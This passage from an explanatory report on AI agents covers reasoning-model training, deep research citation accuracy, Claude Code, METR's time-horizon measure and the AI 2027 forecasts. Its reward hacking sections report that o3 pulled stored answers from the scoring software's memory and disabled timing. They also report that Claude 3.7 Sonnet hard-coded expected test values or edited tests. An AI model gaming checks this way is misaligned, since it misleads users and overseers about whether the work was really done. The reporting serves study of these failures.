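| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2029 | 96th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

The gains extended to real software. On SWE-bench Verified, o1-preview scored 8.1 percentage points higher than GPT-4o, o1 scored 8.6 points higher than o1-preview, and o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1. R1 solved 49.2% of the problems, but Guo and colleagues acknowledged that it was not much better at software engineering than DeepSeek's previous model. They had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks because running the tests to check solutions took too long.

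OpenAI's results from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, are relevant to the earlier comparison of agents and fixed procedures. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra training in programming and a selection procedure designed by its engineers. The system wrote 10,000 candidate solutions for each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 solutions. It scored 213 points, about the middle of the field. OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems with a much simpler selection rule, and it scored 395.64, above the gold medal threshold of about 360.

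In some cases o3 wrote a slow but simple program alongside its fast one and compared their answers on small inputs. Through training, it had learned to do some of the checking that engineers had designed into their version. Agentless had beaten the agents of 2024 because programmers had built checking into a fixed sequence, an advantage that shrinks when the model checks its own work. Comparing o3 with o1 doesn't isolate the effect of self-checking, because o3 had also received far more training.

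### Why open research is harder to train on

R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts were too many to grade by hand. A program can quickly compare a number with the correct answer or run a test, and it applies the same standard every time. Even in mathematics, only some problems suit this kind of grading. DeepSeek trained on problems with a definite final answer and left out proofs because they were too difficult to check.

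A literature review has no single final answer that can be checked against a correct one. For *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark of open research tasks, experts wrote an average of 26 criteria per task. Another language model usually decides whether a report meets each criterion. *Autorubric* (2026) had two models grade reports by the same criteria. OpenAI's deep research product scored 0.62 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 0.77 with Gemini 3 Flash. Both judges ranked Google's product higher than OpenAI's, but the difference was statistically significant with only one judge.

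Such disagreement is a bigger problem in training than in a benchmark, because the model may learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly. DeepSeek used model judges to reward general helpfulness only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because it found that using them for longer could lead the model to exploit them.

*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a later attempt to turn lists of criteria into rewards. The paper also describes ResearchQA, a collection of 21,400 research questions whose criteria come partly from published survey papers. Such collections reduce the work of writing criteria, but the reward still depends on the judge.

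### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. In the shop example, a model could edit the failing test to expect £50 instead of £45. The tests would pass, but customers would still not get their discount. If this happened during training and the scoring software didn't detect it, the attempt would get the same advantage as a real repair, and the model would become more likely to do it again.

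METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test in which METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring software calculated the correct answer in advance, then timed the program and compared its output with that answer. o3's program searched the scoring software's memory for the stored answer and returned it instead of doing the calculation. It also switched off a function needed for accurate timing, so it appeared to finish almost instantly.

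METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time, so it had not simply misunderstood the request. On another task, o3 planned to cheat in most runs even when METR added instructions such as not to cheat.

METR found reward hacking in only 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of METR's tasks, but in every run of one RE-Bench task. The model could read the full scoring code in RE-Bench, which may have made cheating easier. METR's detection methods were crude, so the true rates may be higher. METR excludes the successful cheats it catches from its published ability scores. Counting them would make agents look more capable than they are.

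### The deep research products

Google launched Deep Research for paying Gemini users on 11 December 2024. OpenAI launched a product with the same name on 2 February 2025. Both search the web for several minutes or longer and return a report with links to its sources.

Citron (2024), in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*, gives the example of a student using Deep Research to prepare a presentation on sensors for self-driving cars. The model divides the question into smaller tasks and presents a plan, which the student can change or approve. It then searches, reads what it finds and uses that to choose the next search. Google's *Gemini Deep Research* adds that the model looks for gaps and contradictions in its material as it goes, and runs some searches in parallel. When it has enough material, it drafts the report and revises it after several rounds of self-criticism.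 The scaffold saves progress, so one failed step doesn't force the agent to start again.

OpenAI's agent works in much the same way as Google's but takes longer, between 5 and 30 minutes, compared with "a few minutes" for Google's at launch. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the agent ran on an early version of o3 adapted for web browsing, and could read a user's files and write Python programs to analyse data. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) reports that it was trained by reinforcement learning on difficult browsing and reasoning tasks, and learned from them to abandon unproductive searches. According to the system card, some training tasks had known correct answers, while more open-ended ones had lists of criteria, and a reasoning model graded the agent's responses against these.

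Google's first version used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not a reasoning model, so a company could sell a research agent without the new kind of training. The training does seem to have helped, since Google credits its later switch to a reasoning model with a dramatic improvement in quality and efficiency.

Citron's announcement included no test scores. OpenAI reported that deep research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of more than 3,000 expert-level questions, compared with 9.1% for o1. Deep research had an advantage in this comparison because it could browse the web and run code. On GAIA, a test of practical questions that require tools, it scored 67.4% on the first attempt, above the previous best of 63.6%. Many of GAIA's answers had leaked online, so OpenAI blocked several websites during the test. Both tests require short answers that a program can check, so the scores are weak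 evidence of how accurate or complete a long report would be.

OpenAI found that deep research did better on the company's internal expert tasks when it could make more tool requests. A year earlier, SWE-agent's developers had expected little benefit from larger budgets. OpenAI also warned that deep research sometimes invented facts, had trouble telling reliable sources from rumours, and often failed to convey how uncertain it was.

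### What independent tests found

Citations are the easiest part of a report to test. *ReportBench* (2025) used published academic surveys as a standard and checked whether statements in each agent's reports matched the sources cited for them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links in answers to 100 research questions. It counted a broken link as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page.

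| Measure | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Cited statements that matched their source (*ReportBench*) | 78.9% | 72.9% |
| Uncited statements that were correct (*ReportBench*) | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| Links that did not work (Rao and colleagues) | 10.1% | 18.5% |
| Links that were probably invented (Rao and colleagues) | 3.5% | 13.3% |

The first two rows measure different things, since a statement can be true even when the cited source doesn't support it. But more than a fifth of the time, a reader who checks the cited source won't be able to verify the statement there.

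Rao and colleagues also found that the two deep research agents together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary web search. Most of this difference comes from Google's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% of its links, a lower rate than the average search model, so longer research does not necessarily lead to more invented links.

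Missing material is harder to measure. Google's agent cited only 3.6% of the references in ReportBench's academic surveys, and OpenAI's cited slightly fewer. These figures overstate how much the agents missed, because the surveys had 153 references on average and many supported the same points. *DRBench Pro* (2026) reports that the best commercial products scored only about 40% for recalling relevant information on a newer test, DeepResearch Bench II.

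Reports can also be one-sided. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put debate questions to several products and counted an answer as one-sided unless it included points both for and against. By this measure, 54.7% of answers from OpenAI's deep research with GPT-5 were one-sided, as were 94.8% of those from Microsoft's Copilot in "Think Deeper" mode. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the products tested. A language model made most of the judgments about whether sources supported the statements, and it agreed only moderately with human checkers, so small differences between products mean little.

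In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (August 2026), Hirsch, Wan and Wang still found poor citation in systems where several agents pass material to one another. In one system, AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report began with the agent that coordinated the others. About 31% of that agent's errors were invented content, and the rest were citation mistakes. Agents that summarised a single document made few errors.

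Some of these faults are easy to fix because a program can detect them. Rao and colleagues gave three search models a tool that checks whether a link works, and the share of broken links in the models' answers fell below 1%. But a working link can still lead to a page that does not support the claim it is cited for.

### Claude Code in the terminal

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025. It was the company's first reasoning model (Willison, 2025, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*). Anthropic announced Claude Code at the same time, as a limited research preview. It was the first of the leading AI companies to offer its own reasoning model as a coding agent in the terminal.

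Claude Code could search a project, edit files, write and run tests, and send finished changes to GitHub. While working, the model could thus use the same kind of feedback that reinforcement learning had used in training. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* says the company had focused somewhat less on competition problems and more on the tasks businesses give its models. In early tests, Claude Code completed in one pass some tasks that would normally take a person 45 minutes or more. Anthropic did not say how many tasks it had tried or how often the agent failed.

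Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had a reward hacking problem. Anthropic disclosed in its safety report that the model sometimes wrote code that returned the values the tests expected, or changed the tests themselves, after several attempts at a proper solution had failed. The company traced this behaviour to reinforcement learning. User testing had missed it because it was rare in normal use, but automated checks of the training records caught it. Anthropic reduced the problem before launch but did not eliminate it, and advised developers to ask explicitly for general solutions and to watch for unexpected changes to test files.

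## Measuring agents by the length of the tasks they complete, March 2025

Anthropic gave no success rate with its 45-minute figure for Claude Code. On 19 March 2025 METR published a measure that includes one, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used it to compare six years of language models on one scale. Ordinary benchmark scores are poorly suited to this because older models all score zero on a hard test and newer ones all get nearly full marks on an easy one.

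### The tasks and the people who timed them

METR assembled 170 tasks from three sources. It took 97 from HCAST, its own collection of problems in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people between a minute and 30 hours. Seven were the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks. METR wrote the other 66, which take people between one and 30 seconds each, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed everything longer. Software scored all the tasks.

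| Example task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data between two formats, inferring the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster on a graphics chip | 8 hours |

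To time the HCAST tasks, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR staff did the very short tasks in a web application that timed them precisely. Altogether, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours.

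METR calculated a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. The geometric mean of two times is the square root of their product, so if one person needs 30 minutes and another 120, the task's length is 60 minutes, compared with an ordinary average of 75. The geometric mean gives less weight to a single slow attempt, and it predicted the agents' success better. METR's researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks for which they had no usable human time. They rated every RE-Bench task at eight hours and set its pass mark at the average score of people who had worked on it for seven to nine hours.

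### Running the agents and fitting the curve

Each agent made about eight attempts at each task. Most of the models used the same simple scaffold, which let them run Python programs and terminal commands. METR built different scaffolds for o1-preview and o1, which had trouble using the tools. In o1's scaffold, the model proposed six actions at each step and scored them, and the scaffold carried out the best one. The agents had enough tokens that a larger budget would have made little difference. GPT-2's context window was too small for any of the scaffolds, so METR gave it a zero on all the longer tasks.

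METR then fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is the human time for a task and p(t) is the predicted chance that the model completes it. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and b that best match the results. The horizon, h, is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. The slope, b, measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The expression log2 h − log2 t is the number of times the task's length would have to double to reach the horizon, so the step from 5 minutes to 10 counts as much as the step from 5 hours to 10. METR also gave less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones, so that one kind of problem could not dominate the result.

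If a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.7, its 80% horizon is the task length t at which p(t) = 0.8. The exponential term is then 0.25, so 0.7 × (log2 60 − log2 t) = 1.386. This puts the 80% horizon 1.98 doublings below 60 minutes, at about 15 minutes. With this slope, each doubling of a task's length roughly halves the odds of success, which are about 2 to 1 at 30 minutes, 1 to 1 at 60 minutes and 1 to 2 at 120 minutes.

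### Results from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 29 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes |

The horizon grew about 1,500-fold in the six years from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That is a doubling about every seven months, and a line fitted through all the leading models gave the same rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the best models of the time almost always completed tasks that take people under four minutes, but completed fewer than 10% of those that take more than about four hours.

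Estimates for the same model vary slightly with the details of the analysis. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites METR's March 2026 estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the original tasks, which are about 55 minutes at 50% success and 20 minutes at 80%.

Kwa and colleagues also read samples of failed attempts to see what had changed. Repeating an action that did not work, which is how the agents of 2023 had got stuck, caused 12 of GPT-4's 31 sampled failures but only 2 of o1's 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up early or submitting an answer without checking it, though the tasks it failed were harder.

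Any projection depends more on the growth rate than on the exact horizon of one model. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year if it doubles every seven months, and about tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months. METR noted in 2025 that growth might have sped up since 2024, and *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on its January 2026 update, argued that the faster rate now applied.

| Time since the horizon was one hour | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
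|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.3 hours | 10 hours |
| 2 years | 11 hours | 100 hours |
| 3 years | 35 hours | 1,000 hours |

After three years, the slower rate leads to tasks about a working week long, and the faster rate to tasks about six months long. An error in the starting point matters much less. If all the horizons were ten times too long, a forecast based on the seven-month rate would be off by only about two years. METR was "fairly confident" only that the horizon doubled one to four times a year, which means it grew by 2x to 16x annually.

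### Task difficulty, not running time

A one-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert an hour, not to how long the agent runs unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and need to look up less.

METR does not count a long list of small jobs as a long task. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since many people or agents could share the work. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault and makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

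The 50% success rate that defines a model's horizon is an average across tasks, and a model may succeed every time at some of them and fail every time at others. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. All of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if each attempt had succeeded independently with the probability given by the fitted curve. The time a task takes humans thus leaves out much of what makes it hard for a particular model, and running the agent again after a failure often won't help.

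### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and most can still be completed after a mistake. Real work often lacks these advantages, so a horizon measured on METR's tasks may overstate the length of the real tasks that agents can complete.

Kwa and colleagues tested this by rating the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a limited resource, a changing environment or no way to check an answer along the way. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate to about 8 percentage points below what the task's length alone would predict. METR replies that agents improved just as quickly on the messier tasks. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the tidier and the messier half.

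This is good evidence against a plateau on moderately messy work, but the test included no very messy tasks, so it does not settle whether progress plateaus on those. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8, whereas the researchers thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Messiness can also affect people and agents differently. In one task, the agent had to find a fact in a folder of documents. When METR scrambled the file names and reworded the question to match, people took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question had mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for those words, found nothing because the file used a slightly different name, and guessed. Without the misleading clue, it searched more widely.

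Automatic scoring is also a problem because developers can train models on any task that software can score. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), acknowledged that a test made up of such tasks will almost inevitably overstate performance on real work unless its makers build more realistic tasks than the AI companies do. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

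The gap may be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, the estimated time horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as on Google's. The estimates were converted from the models' scores on another index, not taken from METR's own tests of these models, so the conversion may explain part of the difference.

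### Experts who did not know the code

The people METR timed were skilled but new to the projects they worked on. An employee who has maintained a program for years can often find a fault right away.

To measure the effect, Kwa and colleagues took real issues from one of METR's own software projects and compared how long its maintainers and outside contractors took to resolve them. On the four issues timed for both groups, the contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long. One issue, which called for adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. None of the three models tested fully solved it in about 30 attempts. In general, the models' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'.

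METR accepts the point and advises people to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. If the ratio from these few issues held more widely, a one-hour horizon would correspond to 3 to 12 minutes of a maintainer's work. A company deciding whether to give an agent a job that its own engineers know well should use the shorter, maintainer-based estimate.

The choice of whose working time defines a task's length can also affect the measured growth rate. When METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, it got a doubling time of about 70 days. That benchmark's time estimates assume an engineer who has already spent a few hours learning the code, which makes the easiest problems look very short. METR's contractors tried four problems rated at under 15 minutes and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Underestimating the time needed for easy problems shortens the horizons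 of weak models more than those of strong ones, so the trend looks steeper than it is.

METR probably underestimates the horizons because it ignores failed human attempts. Nearly half of the attempts at the longer tasks failed. METR left out the failures because many contractors gave up for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom or the chance of earning more on another task. But the people who finish a hard task tend to be the faster ones, so its recorded length may be too short. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting the failures raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. The analysis could not test whether METR had assigned better people to the harder tasks, which might change the trend.

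### Too few long tasks

METR had many tasks that take minutes but few that take hours. In *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post, the blogger shash42 pointed out that most of that year's progress was between horizons of one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks. A company could raise its model's score on METR's graph a lot by training the model on a few suitable problems.

Kwa agreed that the shortage had become a problem. The margin of error had usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and it grew as models began to pass most of the tasks. By the end of 2025, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to over 20 hours. He defended the trend, arguing that the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so even large errors in single horizons hardly change the slope. An unusually easy set of tasks also raises all models' horizons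 together. METR added longer tasks in 2026.

This defence works for the six-year trend but not for small differences between two models, and those differences often get the most attention. Kwa saw little point in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the last.

Nguyen and Fithian found that between 2 and 30 minutes, a task's length barely predicted how hard it was for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Much of the progress from GPT-4 to the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell within the 2-to-30-minute range, so the horizon probably exaggerates that progress. They did not dispute the exponential growth overall. When they estimated the models' abilities without assuming that each doubling in length added the same difficulty, the results followed METR's published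 trend almost exactly.

### A success rate of one half

A 50% success rate would be too low for most programming jobs. Kwa and colleagues also estimated 80% horizons, which were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at about the same rate. Kwa later cautioned that the 80% figure is not a fully independent check, because the curve has only two adjustable values. A model that improves on very long tasks can therefore get a lower 80% horizon even if its results on short tasks stay the same.

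The formula also assumes that success rates fall in a particular way as tasks get longer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord considers a simpler pattern, in which an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. If the agent's horizon is one hour, its chance of success then halves with each additional hour. Errors compound with each minute in this model, as they did with each step in Auto-GPT.

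| Task length | METR's curve (b = 0.7) | Constant risk of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 84% |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 71% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 25% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 6% |

The two curves nearly agree on tasks shorter than the horizon and differ widely on longer ones. Both would put the 99% horizon at under a minute, but METR's data can't confirm this. According to Kwa, measuring the 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them, since a few broken tasks would make even a perfect agent seem unreliable.

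METR uses a 50% success rate because that level is the easiest to measure, and METR does not suggest giving agents every task shorter than the horizon. A wrong answer does little harm when a test catches it and a person can run the agent again or take over. Some tasks, where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time.

### Coding, mathematics and computer use compared

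Horizons also depend on the kind of task. Epoch AI, a research group, gives the example of chess, where the same method would have assigned computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, although they could do almost nothing else.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compared several domains using published scores from nine existing benchmarks. Where only an overall percentage was available, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and calculated the time horizon that would produce that percentage. Many of the human times were also rough estimates, some of them based on how long Kwa had taken over similar problems.

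| Domain | 50% horizon of the best models | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, programming contests, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use through websites and screens | 40 to 100 times shorter, or about 2 minutes | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Not directly comparable | Doubling about every 20 months |

The method did not work for some kinds of work. The length of a video hardly affected how well models answered questions about it, so METR gave no horizon for video. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether o1 would succeed, even though better-paid jobs presumably take longer.

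The gap between coding and computer use is far too large to be explained by the roughness of the estimates. It also fits the view that much of coding agents' success comes from working through text. In a sample of failures on OSWorld, a test of tasks in ordinary desktop programs, more than 75% involved clicking in the wrong place, often after the model had made a sensible plan. Misplaced clicks probably do not explain the whole gap, since models did about as badly on WebArena, which supplies the web page's underlying text.

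However, results for coding were similar to those for mathematics and science questions. These domains all involve text and answers that software can check, so the comparison supports a broader class than coding agents. It only partly supports including research agents in that class. METR's own tasks contain some machine learning experiments, but none of the nine benchmarks required a literature review or an original research question.

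As of mid-2025, computer-use agents were about two years behind coding agents but were improving about as quickly. Two years is roughly how long a 50-fold increase in task length takes at one doubling every four months. METR found no clear sign that the lead was growing, even though coding agents get immediate feedback from tests.

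## What forecasters expected of agents in early 2025

In early 2025, forecasters and company leaders made unusually specific predictions about agents. These covered both capability, meaning what agents would be able to do in tests, and deployment, meaning how much people would use them and with what effect. Capability does not guarantee deployment, since a company can have access to a very capable agent and rarely use it.

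### The AI 2027 scenario

The most detailed predictions appeared on 3 April 2025, two weeks after METR's time horizon study. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems surpass people at every task by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had founded the AI Futures Project to produce the scenario. For 2025 and 2026, the team mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, and it considered these forecasts much better grounded than the later ones.

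In the passage on mid-2025, titled "Stumbling Agents", companies advertise computer-use agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses in a spreadsheet, but few people use them. Meanwhile, largely out of public view, "more specialized coding and research agents are beginning to transform their professions".

The scenario contrasts these agents with the AIs of 2024, which could turn bullet points into emails and simple requests into working code. In its version of 2025, the agents work more like employees. Coding agents take instructions through workplace chat programs and make substantial changes on their own, sometimes saving hours or days. Research agents search the internet for half an hour to answer a question. Both are unreliable, and the best cost hundreds of dollars a month, but many companies still find uses for them.

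Part of *AI 2027*'s forecast described products already on sale, such as OpenAI's deep research, and it named Devin as a model for its coding agents. Its predictions of test scores were riskier. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives 72% as the starting point for the SWE-bench Verified forecast, so *AI 2027* predicted a gain of 13 percentage points within a few months.

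| Date in the scenario | Prediction | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Capability |
| Mid-2025 | 65% on OSWorld, compared with 38% for OpenAI's Operator and 70% for a skilled non-expert | Capability |
| Mid-2025 | Personal assistants struggle to find users; coding and research agents begin to transform their professions | Deployment |
| Early 2026 | 80% on OSWorld and 1.3 on RE-Bench, matching top experts given eight hours | Capability |
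| Early 2026 | OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50% faster by using AI | Deployment within one company |
| Late 2026 | Turmoil in the job market for junior software engineers | Deployment |
| Early 2027 | The first Superhuman Coder | Capability |

The prediction that agents would begin to transform a profession is much harder to check than the predicted scores, because the forecasters did not say what would count as beginning to transform one.

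Kokotajlo and colleagues did not think the whole *AI 2027* story was more likely than not. They explained in a later note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, but that their median dates were somewhat later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

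### Why coding and AI research would come first

In AI 2027, OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research because it is racing both American competitors and China. Better agents help its staff find better algorithms, which lead to better agents. The scenario expresses this speedup as a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI, including the time spent waiting for experiments to finish. The multiplier rises to 3 by January 2027.

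AI 2027 also predicted that coding would be easier to improve than most other skills, because an AI company can train on its own large collection of code and programs provide automatic feedback. The agent it forecast for early 2026 has uneven skills. It solves well-specified coding problems very quickly but does badly at a video game it has not played before.

Both reasons apply less to choosing which research to do. In the scenario, OpenBrain's January 2027 model is nearly as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments. But in "research taste", the ability to decide what is worth studying, it only matches a scientist at the 25th percentile of the company's staff.

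In a scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, specialised agents also advance faster than general ones, which are slow and expensive because they must constantly take screenshots. But its specialised agents include financial ones that accountants rely on daily by late 2025, so the forecast gives less weight to the special advantages of code.

### The Superhuman Coder

The turning point in *AI 2027* is the Superhuman Coder. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, a research supplement to the scenario, define it by what a leading AI company could do with it:

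- **Number:** using 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers.
- **Speed:** on average, each agent would complete the coding tasks involved in AI research in a thirtieth of the time the company's best engineer needs.
- **Range:** the agents could do such tasks in any of the human researchers' areas of expertise.

To reach this milestone, a company with 100 research engineers would need to be able to run 3,000 agents, each finishing in one hour a task that takes the company's best engineer 30 hours. The tasks include programming an experiment but not thinking of it or deciding whether to run it before others. The company doesn't have to actually run that many agents, because the milestone only requires the capability.

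Lifland and Jurkovic estimated its date in two ways. The first was to extend METR's time horizon trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025. They assumed a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run rate and the faster growth since 2024.

They then chose the horizon that a Superhuman Coder would need on METR's tasks. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of human work, and Lifland chose ten years. Lifland chose such a long horizon partly because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and METR timed people who were new to the code. The supplement gives six months for real tasks timed with the best engineers.

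They were also unsure whether growth would speed up. Each gave a 40–45% probability to a "superexponential" curve, on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first *n* doublings then take 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months. Taking a working year as 2,000 hours, their central values give these dates before any further adjustment:

| Required horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
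|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months, December 2028 | 29 months, August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months, April 2031 | 37 months, April 2028 |

The choice of curve moves Lifland's date by three years. Lifland and Jurkovic then added about four months for making the agents fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models internally than the ones they sell. They also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research, which made the dates considerably earlier. They ran the calculation many times, drawing most of the inputs from ranges of values, and both forecasters got a median of 2027.

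The second method starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research problems. Lifland and Jurkovic first estimated when an agent would score 1.5, about the level of the best human. They left out two of the seven tasks, one because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. They then listed the abilities such an agent would still lack and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

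| Gap between RE-Bench and a Superhuman Coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing month-long projects, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Working in programs of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handling several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Learning the AI company's own specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
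| Reaching the required speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Measured in months, the forecasters disagreed most about how long the gap on work without tests would take to close. FutureSearch's estimate was three times as long as Lifland's and six times as long as Jurkovic's. This gap also best separates checkable coding tasks from ordinary research.

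| Median date for the Superhuman Coder, April 2025 (80% interval) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon method | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | None |
| Gaps method | 2028 (2025–after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026–after 2050) |
| Overall judgment, including outside factors | 2030 (2026–after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027–after 2050) |

None of the overall medians fell in 2027. In May 2025 Lifland revised the two models, which moved their medians to 2029 and 2030.

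### titotal's critique and the authors' reply

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The critique objected most strongly to the models' superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, an infinite number of doublings fits into 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The horizon then becomes infinite on a fixed date, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date in the simulation was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

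titotal also showed that METR's 11 data points could not settle which curve was right. Two accelerating curves fitted them about equally well, but by 2030 one reached infinity and the other a horizon of a few months.

Other objections concerned how the model worked:

- Even the "exponential" version accelerated, because the authors had added the effect of AI speeding up research.
- Run backwards, the formula for that effect implied that AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up from AI tools was 3–30%.
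- The authors had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation did not use the result. Each forecaster supplied a range of dates instead.
- A graph that the authors had shared as their prediction did not come from the model.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo, and they awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They apologised for the graph, withdrew one argument for superexponential growth and agreed that the second method perhaps should not include RE-Bench. But they still considered Superhuman Coders by 2027 "a serious possibility", with a probability of roughly 25–40% in the revised models.

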